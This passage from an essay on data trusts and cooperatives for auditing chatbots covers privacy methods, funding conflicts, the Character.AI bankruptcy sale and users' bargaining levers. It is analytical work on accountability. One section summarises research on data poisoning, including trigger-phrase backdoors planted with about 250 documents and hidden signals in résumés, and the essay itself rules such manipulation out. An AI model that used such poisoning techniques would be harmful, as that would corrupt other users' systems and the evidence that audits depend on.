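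*OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, relays an allegation that the 20 million logs in the OpenAI case were so heavily redacted that the court called them unusable. The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence, and in July 2026 they asked the judge to impose sanctions (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). A party that redacts evidence against itself has an obvious reason to remove too much. A steward has less reason to do so, but it should still let the auditor check a sample against the originals.

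A secure analysis environment preserves far more evidence. The auditor reads the chats on the steward's computers and can take away only results that the steward has checked for personal details. The auditor can still see that one member mentioned warfarin in March and ibuprofen in May. The drawbacks are mostly practical. Work is slower, and the auditor can't send chats to an outside company's AI model for labelling, so the steward has to run a model on its own machines. Other experts must apply for access before they can check the findings. The steward also shouldn't be able to block a result merely because it dislikes the finding.

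Many statistical offices suppress results about very small groups. If the steward refused to publish any count below ten, it would have to withhold the eight missing warnings. The auditor could combine three months of data to reach a publishable count, but might then be unable to tell whether failures rose after an update. The rule makes more sense for descriptions of people than for counts of failures. Reporting eight failures in 400 conversations identifies nobody, but adding that one involved a woman of 83 in a named village would almost certainly identify her.

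Differential privacy adds random noise to published results, so that they are nearly as likely whether or not any one person's data is included. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller ε means more privacy. For any two pools that differ by one member, the probability of any given result can differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A common method for counts draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with a scale of:

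Δ ÷ ε

Here Δ is the most that one member could change the count, which is 1 if the auditor counts members who received a dangerous answer. With ε at 1, the published count will be within about 3 of the true count 95% of the time. A true count of 8 might appear as 5 or 11, which is still useful. But a true count of 1 could easily appear as 0, and a true count of 0 could appear as 1, so the published count can't establish that a rare failure happened.

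Counting conversations instead of members requires much more noise. If a member can contribute 100 conversations, Δ rises to 100, and the noise can reach 300 in either direction. Repeated audits also weaken the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest accounting, a steward that wanted to publish 12 monthly counts of affected members with a total ε of 1 would have to limit each month's ε to one-twelfth. The noise in each count could then reach 36, enough to hide a rise from eight to 16.

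Differential privacy therefore suits public statistics on common topics better than searches for rare failures. It also doesn't address Viljoen's concern, because it hides each member's contribution but leaves patterns across the group visible. An insurer could still learn the pattern about antidepressants and apply it to strangers.

For the warfarin audit, the steward would do best to remove people's names, keep drug names and let auditors read the chats in a secure environment. It could publish exact failure counts with few details about the people, and use differential privacy only for general statistics about the pool. Auditors would still see intimate conversations, and members should know that before they join.

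## Funding, conflicts of interest and insolvency

A steward has to raise money every year to remove names, run a secure environment and pay pharmacists to read flagged conversations. Whoever supplies the money gains some influence over which audits go ahead. If the money runs out, somebody has to decide what happens to the members' conversations.

### Ways to pay for a pool

Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a limited audit at $300,000 to $600,000. If a pool of 20,000 members supported one such audit a year, each member's share would be $15 to $30, before the steward's staff costs. Many people who subscribe to a chatbot could afford that, but few may want to pay for an audit that mostly helps other people. If a $20 fee drove away 90% of members, the remaining 2,000 would raise $40,000, and they would probably be richer and more worried about AI than those who left.

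| Source of money | Conflict it creates | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Member fees | The steward avoids audits that paying members might dislike, and poorer users stay out | Members, and auditors who compare the membership with surveys of users |
| Grants | The steward picks audits that suit the funder | Auditors it turned down, if it publishes its refusals |
| Public money | The steward goes easy on the government's own AI systems | Journalists, opposition politicians and public spending watchdogs |
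| Audit fees | The steward favours auditors who bring repeat business, or the providers who pay them | Rival auditors |
| Litigation proceeds | The steward gains if an audit finds harm, and may hold evidence back for a trial | The provider's lawyers |
| Selling data or licences to AI companies | The steward gains by collecting and keeping as much as it can, and its customers are the companies under audit | Perhaps nobody, unless it has to publish its contracts |

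Selling data creates the worst conflict of interest and may not raise much. When the companion chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt, a buyer bid a little over $32 million for its brand, apps, models and adult users' accounts, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). About 19 million of those accounts were American. Even if the whole bid had been for the users' chats, it would come to less than $2 an account, and at that rate the pool's 20,000 histories would bring in under $40,000. An AI company might pay more for long histories with complaints attached, but it would have to pay several times more to cover even the cheapest audit.

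A mixture of grants and audit fees looks like the least bad way to fund these organisations, provided every auditor pays the same published fee whatever the audit finds. Grants can still create conflicts of interest. TRANSFER, an American gallery that is turning itself into a data cooperative for digital artists, has received money from two foundations linked to Filecoin, a data storage network, and uses Filecoin for its backups. An outsider can't tell whether the grants affected the artists' choice of supplier, though it may well have been the best one.

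### Which trusts and cooperatives have lasted

Most data trusts have ended as pilots. The Open Data Institute ran three in 2018 and 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data in Greenwich, London. They produced reports but no lasting trust. The Data Trusts Initiative, a Cambridge-based programme that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, later backed three more, concerning family doctors' records, a study of children born in Scotland, and the town of Brixham in Devon. These pilots explored what people wanted from a trust and how to design one, but there is little sign that any became self-supporting. Sidewalk Labs dropped its proposed trust in Toronto in 2019, before it had managed any data, and abandoned the whole development in May 2020.

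Some cooperatives have lasted longer. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, dates from 2015. *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* (Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues, 2025) still lists it as an example, along with the Spanish health cooperative Salus.coop, but gives no membership or income figures for either. The paper also reports that the Driver's Seat Cooperative is now at the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a research group at Princeton University.

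Nicole and colleagues wrote *From Theory to Action* (2025) for the Project Liberty Institute and the Decentralization Research Center, two American non-profits that favour data cooperatives as alternatives to large technology companies. Even so, they describe most organisations founded as data cooperatives as still in development. They also recount the non-profits' earlier interviews with 16 experts, who agreed that data cooperatives were promising but rare and often small.

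Cooperatives have trouble raising money to start. Venture capital funds expect to get their money back by selling their shares, usually when another company buys the business or it goes public. That is hard to offer when members want to keep control of the cooperative. Some founders therefore pair a cooperative with an investor-backed company. Nicole and colleagues warn that the company may keep all the bargaining power and leave the cooperative a "dependent shell". In a chatbot pool, the company might own the servers and the export software, so it could refuse to run an audit that members had voted for.

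Older cooperatives show that the form can last. More than 60% of the nearly 1,700 agricultural cooperatives in the United States are over 50 years old. But farmers already had crops to sell, and the government helped with technical advice and favourable tax rules. Some data cooperatives have a comparable product. The Credit Union Data Exchange, formed in 2023, pools anonymised records from credit unions and lets approved investors, retailers and financial technology firms use them for a fee. The income covers its costs and the credit unions share the rest. Credit union leaders hold every seat on its board, so the account holders whose spending the records describe have only an indirect say. This description comes from the research institute that helped found the exchange, and it covers the plan but not how much money the exchange has made.

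European data spaces, which are shared systems through which organisations exchange data, have had similar trouble. *Why many data space initiatives face a financing gap* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, reports that over 85% struggle to find stable funding beyond temporary subsidies, and that many stall after the pilot. Data spaces mostly serve organisations that can afford to pay, so a pool of volunteers' chats would probably find stable funding even harder to get. A steward should expect to depend on grants for years and plan for losing them.

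### Pools that already collect chatbot conversations

The ChatGPT Data Collective, launched in July 2025, gives people personal insights and non-cash rewards for uploading their exported histories. SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT Data Collective launches to give users control* (2025) describes its aim as shifting power over AI training data towards users. Techzine reports that contributors receive digital tokens according to the quantity and quality of their data. Token holders vote on who gets access to the pool, how they may use it and which tools to fund.

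Token holders could vote to let in an auditor, but they have a financial reason to prefer a company that wants training data. An auditor who pays nothing doesn't add to the pool's value, and might reduce it by embarrassing a likely customer. Paying by quantity also gives people a reason to pad their histories with conversations they wouldn't otherwise have had. Members can delete their data from the pool, which is an advantage over most collections, but this can't undo the training of a model that has already used it.

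Data unions bargain over members' data much as trade unions bargain over pay. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, thinks the time may be right for them because antitrust law has done little to restrain large platforms. However, Nicole and colleagues find that very few exist, and that they often focus on making money and give members limited democratic control. A data union could negotiate a good price for its members' data from an AI company without learning anything about whether the company's chatbot was safe.

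The *Public AI Data Flywheel* comes closer to accountability. Users of a public chatbot choose conversations to share, reviewers check them, and the resulting dataset helps evaluate and improve public AI. Each contribution has a licence and a visible history, so an auditor could see whether anyone had changed it, but the history could also make it harder to remove a conversation completely. The project also tests the kind of AI its organisers want to build, whereas an audit pool would examine a company that might not want the attention.

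### A trusted collector with a company attached

A steward's interests can diverge from its members' even if the steward is a charity. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, counsels people, many of them suicidal, by text message. In January 2022 Politico reported that it had shared anonymised conversations with Loris, a company it had spun off, which used them to develop customer service software. The charity owned part of Loris and expected a share of its revenue. For a time, both had the same chief executive.

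The people who texted had technically agreed to this, because the charity had sent them a link to its terms. The terms ran to about 50 paragraphs, and few people in a crisis would read them. Within days of the report, the charity stopped sharing the data with Loris and asked it to delete what it had received.

Nobody showed that Loris had identified or harmed anyone, and the charity could argue that the income would pay for more counselling. That argument made the conflict hard to resolve. The board had to judge whether the deal was fair to the texters while hoping that it would fund the charity. danah boyd, a well-known researcher on technology and privacy, was one of the directors who approved the deal, and she later wrote that the board had been wrong to share the data. Having experts on a steward's board is evidently not enough to prevent such decisions. The people whose messages went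 to Loris couldn't object either, because they couldn't see where the messages had gone.

A similar arrangement might tempt the steward of an audit pool. The steward could set up a company that used members' conversations to build safety tests and sold the tests to chatbot providers. The steward could truthfully say that the tests made chatbots safer, but would lose customers whenever an audit offended a provider.

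Members can't remove a steward who does this if they have no vote. User Cooperative, an American start-up that is building a web browser, plans to elect its board by one member, one vote. But it has put off member voting until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in total revenue, to protect itself from a takeover while it is small. This concern has some merit, since a few hundred organised people could capture a small cooperative. Under the same rule, though, the hypothetical pool would have to grow 75-fold before any member could vote.

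### When members want different things

Some members will join to make money and others to support audits. The voting rules decide which group wins. Suppose 1,000 members share 100 conversations each and the other 19,000 share five each. If the pool gives one vote per conversation, which is roughly how a token system that rewards quantity works, the first group has 100,000 votes and the second has 95,000. The first group, only 5% of the members, could then sell the pool to an AI company against everyone else's wishes. Giving each member one vote avoids this, but the 1,000 members who contributed the most, and would suffer the most from a leak, could easily be outvoted.

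If most members approved a sale, those who objected should be able to remove their conversations before the buyer received any.

### Compensation or publication

A member's interests can conflict with the public's. Suppose the provider offers the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin $50,000 for her stomach bleed if she keeps quiet and withdraws her conversations from the pool. She has medical bills and wants to accept. The auditor wants to publish the case because thousands of other people may be asking the same question.

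The steward shouldn't try to stop her. She can withdraw her consent without the steward's approval, and a body that owes her loyalty can't ask her to give up $50,000 to benefit strangers. But the auditor may not need her case. If the auditor invents a patient on warfarin and gets the same bad answer, it can publish that result without using anything of hers. This test is best run as soon as her complaint arrives, since the provider may update the chatbot while the lawyers negotiate.

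The steward would face a harder choice if the provider made the offer to all 40 members who had complained about missing warnings, at a total cost of $2 million, on condition that the steward dropped the audit. Trustees might feel obliged to accept unless the founding terms also named public audits as a purpose. The simplest rule is that each member may settle her own claim, but the steward may never agree to suppress an audit. The steward should tell people before they join that a provider may offer injured members less under this rule, because it can't pay to have the audit dropped.

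### What the steward and the auditor each want

The steward's interests also conflict with the auditor's. A leak could destroy the pool, so the steward has reason to share as little data as possible, while the auditor wants full histories. The steward may also want a frightening result to attract members and grants. If half the members had joined after one newspaper campaign about dangerous advice, an honest auditor would have to report that, even though doing so would make the findings look weaker and the steward look careless.

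The steward and the auditor should agree on the terms before anyone sees a result. The auditor would control the report's content, including anything about the pool. The steward would have perhaps 30 days to check the report for personal details, and someone independent of both would settle disputes. The agreement should also give the auditor the figures on how members were recruited, because a steward could otherwise hide a bias in the pool without altering any conversations.

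### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its users had confided in "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company put these conversations up for sale along with its app.

Users had some reason to expect that Character.AI would not sell their data. Its privacy policy said, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a chatbot on the service told users who asked that it would not share their conversations without their explicit permission. But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information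 if someone bought the business. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, while looking for a buyer.

The date matters because restrictions on selling personal data under American bankruptcy law depend on the privacy policy in force when a company files. If that policy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders, the company can't sell the data unless a court approves the sale. A company that expects to fail can loosen its policy before it files. A judge can also approve a sale that breaks the policy after a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court, is appointed. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman in this case.

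Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app and chats, offering $10 million. Its owners had registered it the day before Character.AI chose it. The judge accepted it as the lead bidder on condition that Character.AI name its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". In it, Character.AI made promises about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy rules for afterwards (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). An earlier draft of the contract had omitted all nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia wanted (Rijo (2026),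 *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to sell user data in bankruptcy. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and included IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling sensitive chats, and asked the court at least to exclude children's chats, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Oregon's Department of Justice warned that the buyer would not have to honour deletion requests (Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield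 Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*). Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, urged the court to pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knew whether the company had collected the data lawfully.

The objections seem to have had some effect. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with its higher bid of over $32 million, and the company now says that under-18s' accounts and data will not go to the buyer. Adults' chats will still be transferred. Character.AI denies that this is "a sale of user data to a data buyer" and says the chats are moving so that people can keep using their accounts. That is reasonable, because someone who has talked to the same character for two years might prefer a new owner to losing their account and chats. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is due on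 7 and 8 December.

A failing steward of an audit pool can't justify passing its records on by arguing that deletion would harm members. They still have their own accounts with the chatbot provider, so they would lose almost nothing if the steward deleted its copies.

### Whether a trust would protect a pool better

If a trustee goes bankrupt, its creditors generally can't take property that it holds for someone else. A court can appoint a new trustee, and the trust continues. If Character.AI had held the rights over its users' chats on trust for them, it could not have sold those rights to pay its own debts. An ordinary cooperative's assets are more exposed because the cooperative owns them, and a liquidator has to raise as much money from them as possible for its creditors.

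However, a pool is more likely to fail because it can't pay its own bills, and a trust gives less protection in that case. Trustees can usually reimburse themselves from the trust's property for costs they have properly incurred. If they can't pay the company hosting the conversations, it may be able to claim through the same right. The dispute over whether data counts as property could also give creditors grounds for a claim, especially if the steward has mixed members' chats with its own business records.

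The terms on which members contribute their conversations may therefore matter more than the legal form. A member could give the steward a non-transferable licence that covers only audits and ends if she leaves, which would leave a liquidator with little to sell. In the EU, a buyer that wanted to train a model on the conversations would also need its own legal basis under the GDPR, and consent to safety audits wouldn't provide one. In the United States, a non-profit steward has some extra protection, because creditors can't force it into bankruptcy and any sale must comply with the ordinary law on transfers by non-profits.

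### Safeguards worth paying for

Independent trustees are useful if the people who raise the money don't choose them. Nicole and colleagues suggest making a cooperative the trustee, so that members elect the people who owe them a fiduciary duty. The elected trustees could still approve a bad deal to avoid closing the data pool, as Crisis Text Line's board might have done if it had been shorter of money.

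A separate audit committee deals with that problem more directly. It would decide which auditors get access, have no role in fundraising and publish its reasons whenever it refused someone. Members could elect half the committee, and outside bodies such as patients' associations could appoint the rest. Everyone on it would need a fixed term, because a board that could dismiss the committee at any time would in effect control it.

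Disclosure takes little effort, but the Crisis Text Line case shows that it achieves little in the middle of a long document. A steward should publish a short list of its funders, the amounts they gave and any shares it owns in other companies. It should also tell members about a new commercial deal before the deal starts, while they can still leave. A steward could sensibly refuse all money from providers under audit from the first day. A cap on contributions from any other single funder would have to wait, because a new pool may have only one grant.

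Wind-down rules matter most, because a failing steward will have few staff left and may have an attractive offer for its data. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to train its models. The rules should require the steward to delete members' conversations by default, and to transfer a member's conversations to another non-profit only if that member agrees at the time. They should also require the steward to set aside enough money to do this. The audit reports, failure counts and anonymous descriptions of failures could go to a library or university.

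Courts often refuse to enforce terms that take assets away from an organisation because it has gone bankrupt, and in the United States a steward that deleted its records after filing for bankruptcy could be breaking the law. The rules should therefore take effect earlier, for example when the steward has less than six months' money left. Routinely deleting conversations after each audit would protect members better still, because the steward could not sell them later.

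## Bargaining power against the provider

A steward with secure funding may still face a provider that refuses to cooperate. Suppose the provider has 500 million users and won't tell the auditor which model versions and system prompts it used in the members' health conversations. The pool's 20,000 members are only 0.004% of those users. To change the provider's mind, the steward needs something the provider would lose by refusing or gain by agreeing.

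### Withholding data

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines data leverage as the power that people's data gives them over technology companies whose products depend on it. People can use this power by withholding or deleting data (a data strike), supplying misleading data, or giving their data to a competitor.

The best evidence on data strikes comes from simulations of film recommendations. *Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) used a million ratings by 6,040 people and retrained a recommender without the strikers' ratings. The strikers kept using the system, but as anonymous guests. With everyone's data, the system put 77.4% of the films people had liked at the top of their lists. After a strike by 30% of users, the figure fell to 76.7%.

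The strike did more damage than it appears from those figures. Ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, would have lowered the score by only 1.4 points, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalisation. But the strikers bore much of the loss. In a dataset with 20 times as many ratings, a 30% strike reduced that benefit for other users by only 4%, compared with 25% in the smaller dataset. A large dataset contains many people with similar tastes, so the system can still personalise without data from some of them.

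Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put 30% of Netflix's users at about 55 million people. For the hypothetical provider, 30% would be 150 million, or 7,500 times the pool's membership. A strike would probably also reduce a chatbot's quality less than a film recommender's, because much of a chatbot's training comes from text that its users didn't write. Members who have already opted out of model training would withhold no additional training data by striking.

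### Why erasure is a weak threat

Delacroix and Lawrence expected the right to erasure to give trustees bargaining power, provided that they could exercise it and take the data elsewhere. But deleting a conversation from the provider's servers doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. The simulated strikes worked because the researchers retrained the recommender after each deletion, whereas a real company can delete the conversations and keep the model.

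Regulators can sometimes go further. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that regulators could order the deletion of a model if its developer had trained it unlawfully. Both remedies are for companies that broke the rules, so a member who has changed her mind about a lawful use couldn't expect either.

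Erasure would also destroy evidence. If the woman who took ibuprofen with warfarin had her conversations erased, the provider would delete its own log of the exchange, including the fields she never saw. She would still have her export, but the provider could no longer confirm that it was genuine, and her share link would stop working. A provider expecting a critical audit might welcome 20,000 erasure requests. A steward that expects a dispute should instead ask the provider in writing to preserve the members' records.

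Opting out of future training is safer because it leaves the provider's logs intact. But this option also depends on the provider. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a new tendency for companies to revise their terms of service to force consent to training.

### When small groups can shift a model

Research on algorithmic collective action, in which groups coordinate changes to their data to teach a model something specific, seems to contradict the data-strike results. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, trained a language model to label almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés with skills. By altering fewer than 100 résumés and their labels, they could make the model assign a chosen skill to almost any résumé that carried a hidden signal. When they could change only the résumés, they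 needed a few hundred.

The two sets of results are compatible because a strike removes information that the model can usually get from other people, while a coordinated group adds a pattern that nobody else's data contradicts. Hardt and colleagues found that rare signals needed the fewest participants.

One hundred résumés in 30,000 is about 0.3%. The same share of 500 million users would be 1.7 million people, more than 80 times the pool of 20,000. But the number of people may matter more than their share. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to make language models of several sizes produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, even though the larger models had trained on far more data. A group of 20,000 might therefore be able to affect some narrow behaviour.

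Poor coordination can easily undermine such efforts. In simulations in *Sync or Sink* (Karan, 2025), it could cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%, and a group twice as large but four times as noisy could do worse than the smaller one. According to *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), when several groups act at once, their success depends on both their sizes and how closely their goals align.

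The company's own choices also affect a group's bargaining power. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, found that groups had to be larger when a company trained its model with differential privacy. They warn that companies could use privacy as a pretext to resist collective action, but found no specific evidence of this. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, point out a more basic limitation: the earlier methods work only if the provider retrains on the group's altered data.

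These methods are a poor fit for an audit pool. Changing a chatbot's behaviour would not give the auditor the provider's records, so the steward could use manipulation only as a threat. Manipulation might break computer misuse laws and could harm other users. It would also ruin the pool's evidence, since the provider could blame any dangerous answer on tampering. A steward should publicly rule out manipulation.

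### Leaving for a competitor

If a pool of 20,000 members leaves and one in twenty was paying $20 a month, the provider loses $240,000 a year, less than the estimated cost of even a limited audit. Losing the 19,000 who don't pay might save it money, unless advertising to them covered the cost of serving them. A hospital group that buys thousands of accounts has far more influence and could insist on audit access before signing a contract. The steward may achieve more by giving its findings to such a customer than by organising a boycott.

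Members could also give their data to a rival. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated this for two recommendation tasks and two classification tasks. When 5% of a large company's users contributed their data, a small competitor got at least halfway from a low baseline to the large company's performance. With 20%, it got at least 80% of the way. When 30% of users also deleted their data from the large company, the gap closed by at most another five percentage points.

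A competitor with little data gains a lot from each new batch, while a company with a great deal is barely affected by losing one. The pool is far below 1% of a large provider's users, the smallest group in these simulations, but a small developer would care more about the amount of data than about that share. In two months, the pool would produce more conversations than the entire WildChat dataset contains.

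The steward would still have good reasons not to supply members' data for training a rival's model. Members agreed only to audits, and OpenAI's 2025 terms barred people from using its answers to develop competing models. An auditor would also have trouble looking independent if its evidence came from a steward that supplied the provider's competitor.

### Publicity and lawsuits

One verified dangerous answer can make the news even if the pool is small. A provider that dismisses the pool as unrepresentative also invites journalists to ask for its own figures. Publicity is less useful for failures that aren't newsworthy. The steward can bargain only over when it publishes, because the rule against suppressing audits prevents it from offering silence in return for access. It could give the provider 30 days to respond before publication, and longer if the provider used the time to let the auditor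 check its logs.

A lawsuit needs only one member with a good claim. Six drivers were enough to win the order that Uber then defied.

A pool with more members can make a dispute more expensive for the provider. Many American consumer contracts, including OpenAI's, require individual arbitration, and the company usually pays most of the fees. In 2020 a judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with about 5,000 couriers, which meant more than $9 million in fees. Many companies have since changed their terms so that arbitrators can handle similar claims in batches. Each member would also need a valid legal claim, and most have probably suffered no harm. Arbitration is usually private, so even a successful campaign might produce nothing that an auditor could publish.

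### Offering useful evidence

The provider has far more conversations than the pool, but it doesn't know what people did after reading an answer, and it can't see its users' conversations with rival chatbots. If members use several services, the steward could tell the provider that its chatbot misses a drug warning four times as often as a competitor's. The steward could also put the provider's engineers in touch with a member who ended up in hospital.

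This evidence keeps its value as the provider grows, because a sample of 100,000 conversations gives almost the same precision for a chatbot with 500 million users as for one with five million. The pool needs enough conversations to find failures, but not a large share of all users.

Regulation could make providers more interested in working with data trusts and cooperatives. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services, and Terzis and colleagues note that the Act invites platforms to engage with the groups those risks affect. A provider that had worked with patients who pool their data could cite that work in its assessment.

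The provider might accept the evidence and give nothing in return. A responsible steward can't withhold details of a failure that is putting people in hospital until it gets a better deal, but it can ask for something in exchange for continuing to help, for instance by retesting each new version or interviewing members. The first request should be small, such as asking the provider to confirm that a sample of transcripts is genuine and name the exact model version behind each one.

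| Lever | How much size matters | Main drawback for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding or erasing data | It depends on the share of all users | Erasure destroys the provider's records |
| Manipulating training data | Numbers help, but so do coordination and a rare signal | The pool's own logs become suspect |
| Leaving | Lost revenue matters, so one large customer can outweigh the pool | The supply of new conversations ends |
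| Giving data to a rival | The amount of data matters more than the share | The steward looks partisan |
| Publicity | One verified case can be enough | Dull failures attract little attention |
| Litigation | One claimant can start, and more can raise the cost | It is slow, and arbitration is usually private |
| Useful evidence | The pool needs enough data to find failures | The provider may give nothing back |

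### How Facebook responded to outside audits

A provider can also put pressure on the steward. The Ad Observatory at New York University studied political advertising on Facebook with about 16,000 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why it had shown them. In October 2020, shortly before the US presidential election, Facebook told the researchers to shut the project down and delete the data. The researchers refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its official research tools. The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' own browsers.

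Facebook said it was protecting privacy in line with an order from the FTC. Two days later, a senior FTC official wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and found that it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. A chatbot provider could make the privacy argument more convincingly, because chat histories are full of details about people who never joined the pool.

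AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, gave in sooner. About 1,500 volunteers had installed its extension to show how Instagram, which Facebook owns, ranked posts. The results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service and data protection law, and hinted at more formal steps. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening legal action.

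Companies can also obstruct research without contacting anyone. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that a change to Facebook's code had disabled ProPublica's tool for collecting political ads from volunteers.

A chatbot provider could use all these tactics. OpenAI's 2025 terms prohibited extracting answers automatically, which could give the company grounds to act against a browser extension, but hardly against members who use OpenAI's own export button. Closing 20,000 customers' accounts would look vindictive, but closing the auditor's few test accounts would attract less attention and prevent the auditor from repeating members' questions. The steward should therefore collect exports before making any demands, arrange for a second auditor to hold separate accounts, and set aside money for lawyers.

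### Legal protection for researchers and donors

The EU now gives researchers more protection than AlgorithmWatch had. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must let qualifying researchers, including some at non-profits, use data that is publicly accessible on their services. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access, including by banning researchers in its terms from collecting public data independently.

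Private chats aren't publicly accessible, so an auditor would need the separate route for vetted researchers, which opened in October 2025. Terzis and colleagues explain that a researcher must belong to a research organisation and apply for a specific project on systemic risks, and that the platform can propose another way to study the question. Neither route gives general immunity to a steward that collects private chats through an extension. Donors are in a stronger position because a provider's terms can't remove their GDPR right to a copy of their data.

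Britain's Online Safety Act required the regulator, Ofcom, to report on researchers' access to data, but created no equivalent of vetted researchers. A 2025 law allows ministers to create access rules.

The United States relies more on court rulings. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people allowed to use a computer system don't commit a federal crime merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Since 2022, the Justice Department has also told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but an audit of medical advice may not count as security research.

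Companies can still sue for breach of contract. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had collected posts for a report on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. A small steward could struggle to pay for its defence even if it won such a case.

American donors have some legal protection. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid customers to publish honest reviews or assessments of a product's performance, but it doesn't clearly stop a company from closing a reviewer's account. California bars companies from retaliating against people who use their privacy rights, which would help a member whose provider closed her account because she requested her data.

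### The case for collective bargaining

Nicholas Vincent, who led the research on data strikes, has since made the best case for optimism. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) note that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes the price of information towards zero and most of the value goes to companies that can gather and process it on a huge scale. They argue that people who produce information could get better terms by negotiating together through intermediaries they trust. The proposal covers users' records from AI chatbots. The terms could include reporting requirements as well as payment, and audit access would fit easily among them.

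They also argue that companies would benefit, because people supply better data when they have a stake in how others use it. This is plausible for a medical chatbot. A nurse who trusted the arrangement might explain why an answer was dangerous, which is more useful to the provider than a thumbs-down.

Specialised pools would have more influence than general ones. If one in 200 of the provider's users took a blood thinner, that group would number 2.5 million, and a pool of 20,000 of them would make up 0.8% of it, compared with 0.004% of all users. The film simulations offer some support for this. When half the women went on strike, the quality of recommendations fell about four times as much for the remaining women as for men, although the drop was still under 0.4%.

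A pool has bargaining power only if the provider needs something it can't get without an agreement. A chatbot company already has its users' conversations, and its terms may let it train on them. Even news publishers, who can threaten to withhold valuable articles, may lack bargaining power if AI companies can do without licences, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*. It gives the example of Google, which did not let publishers opt out of its AI summaries without also leaving Google search. A pool would do better to bargain over members' future cooperation, such as follow-up interviews and expert corrections, than over conversations the provider already holds.

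Several pools would also have to make the same demands, or the provider could sign with whichever steward asked for the least access. Negotiating jointly could expose the pools to antitrust claims, so Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities to clarify or expand what such groups may do. They also call for better ways to estimate how much particular data improves a model, since neither side can easily price the data now.

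Trade unions took decades to solve similar problems. In many countries, the law now also requires employers to negotiate with a recognised union, but no comparable law requires an AI company to respond to the steward of a data trust or cooperative.

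## Evidence that only the provider holds

A pool of users' data can show that a provider's chatbot recommended ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin, even if the provider refuses to cooperate. The pool usually can't show why the chatbot did so or how many other people got the same answer. More members wouldn't help, because users never receive the records an auditor would need.

### What no member can supply

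Suppose that in May the provider told its chatbot to keep answers under 100 words. To determine whether this instruction caused the chatbot to drop the drug warnings, an auditor needs the system prompt and the date it changed. Members' logs would show that answers got shorter, but a new model could also have shortened them.

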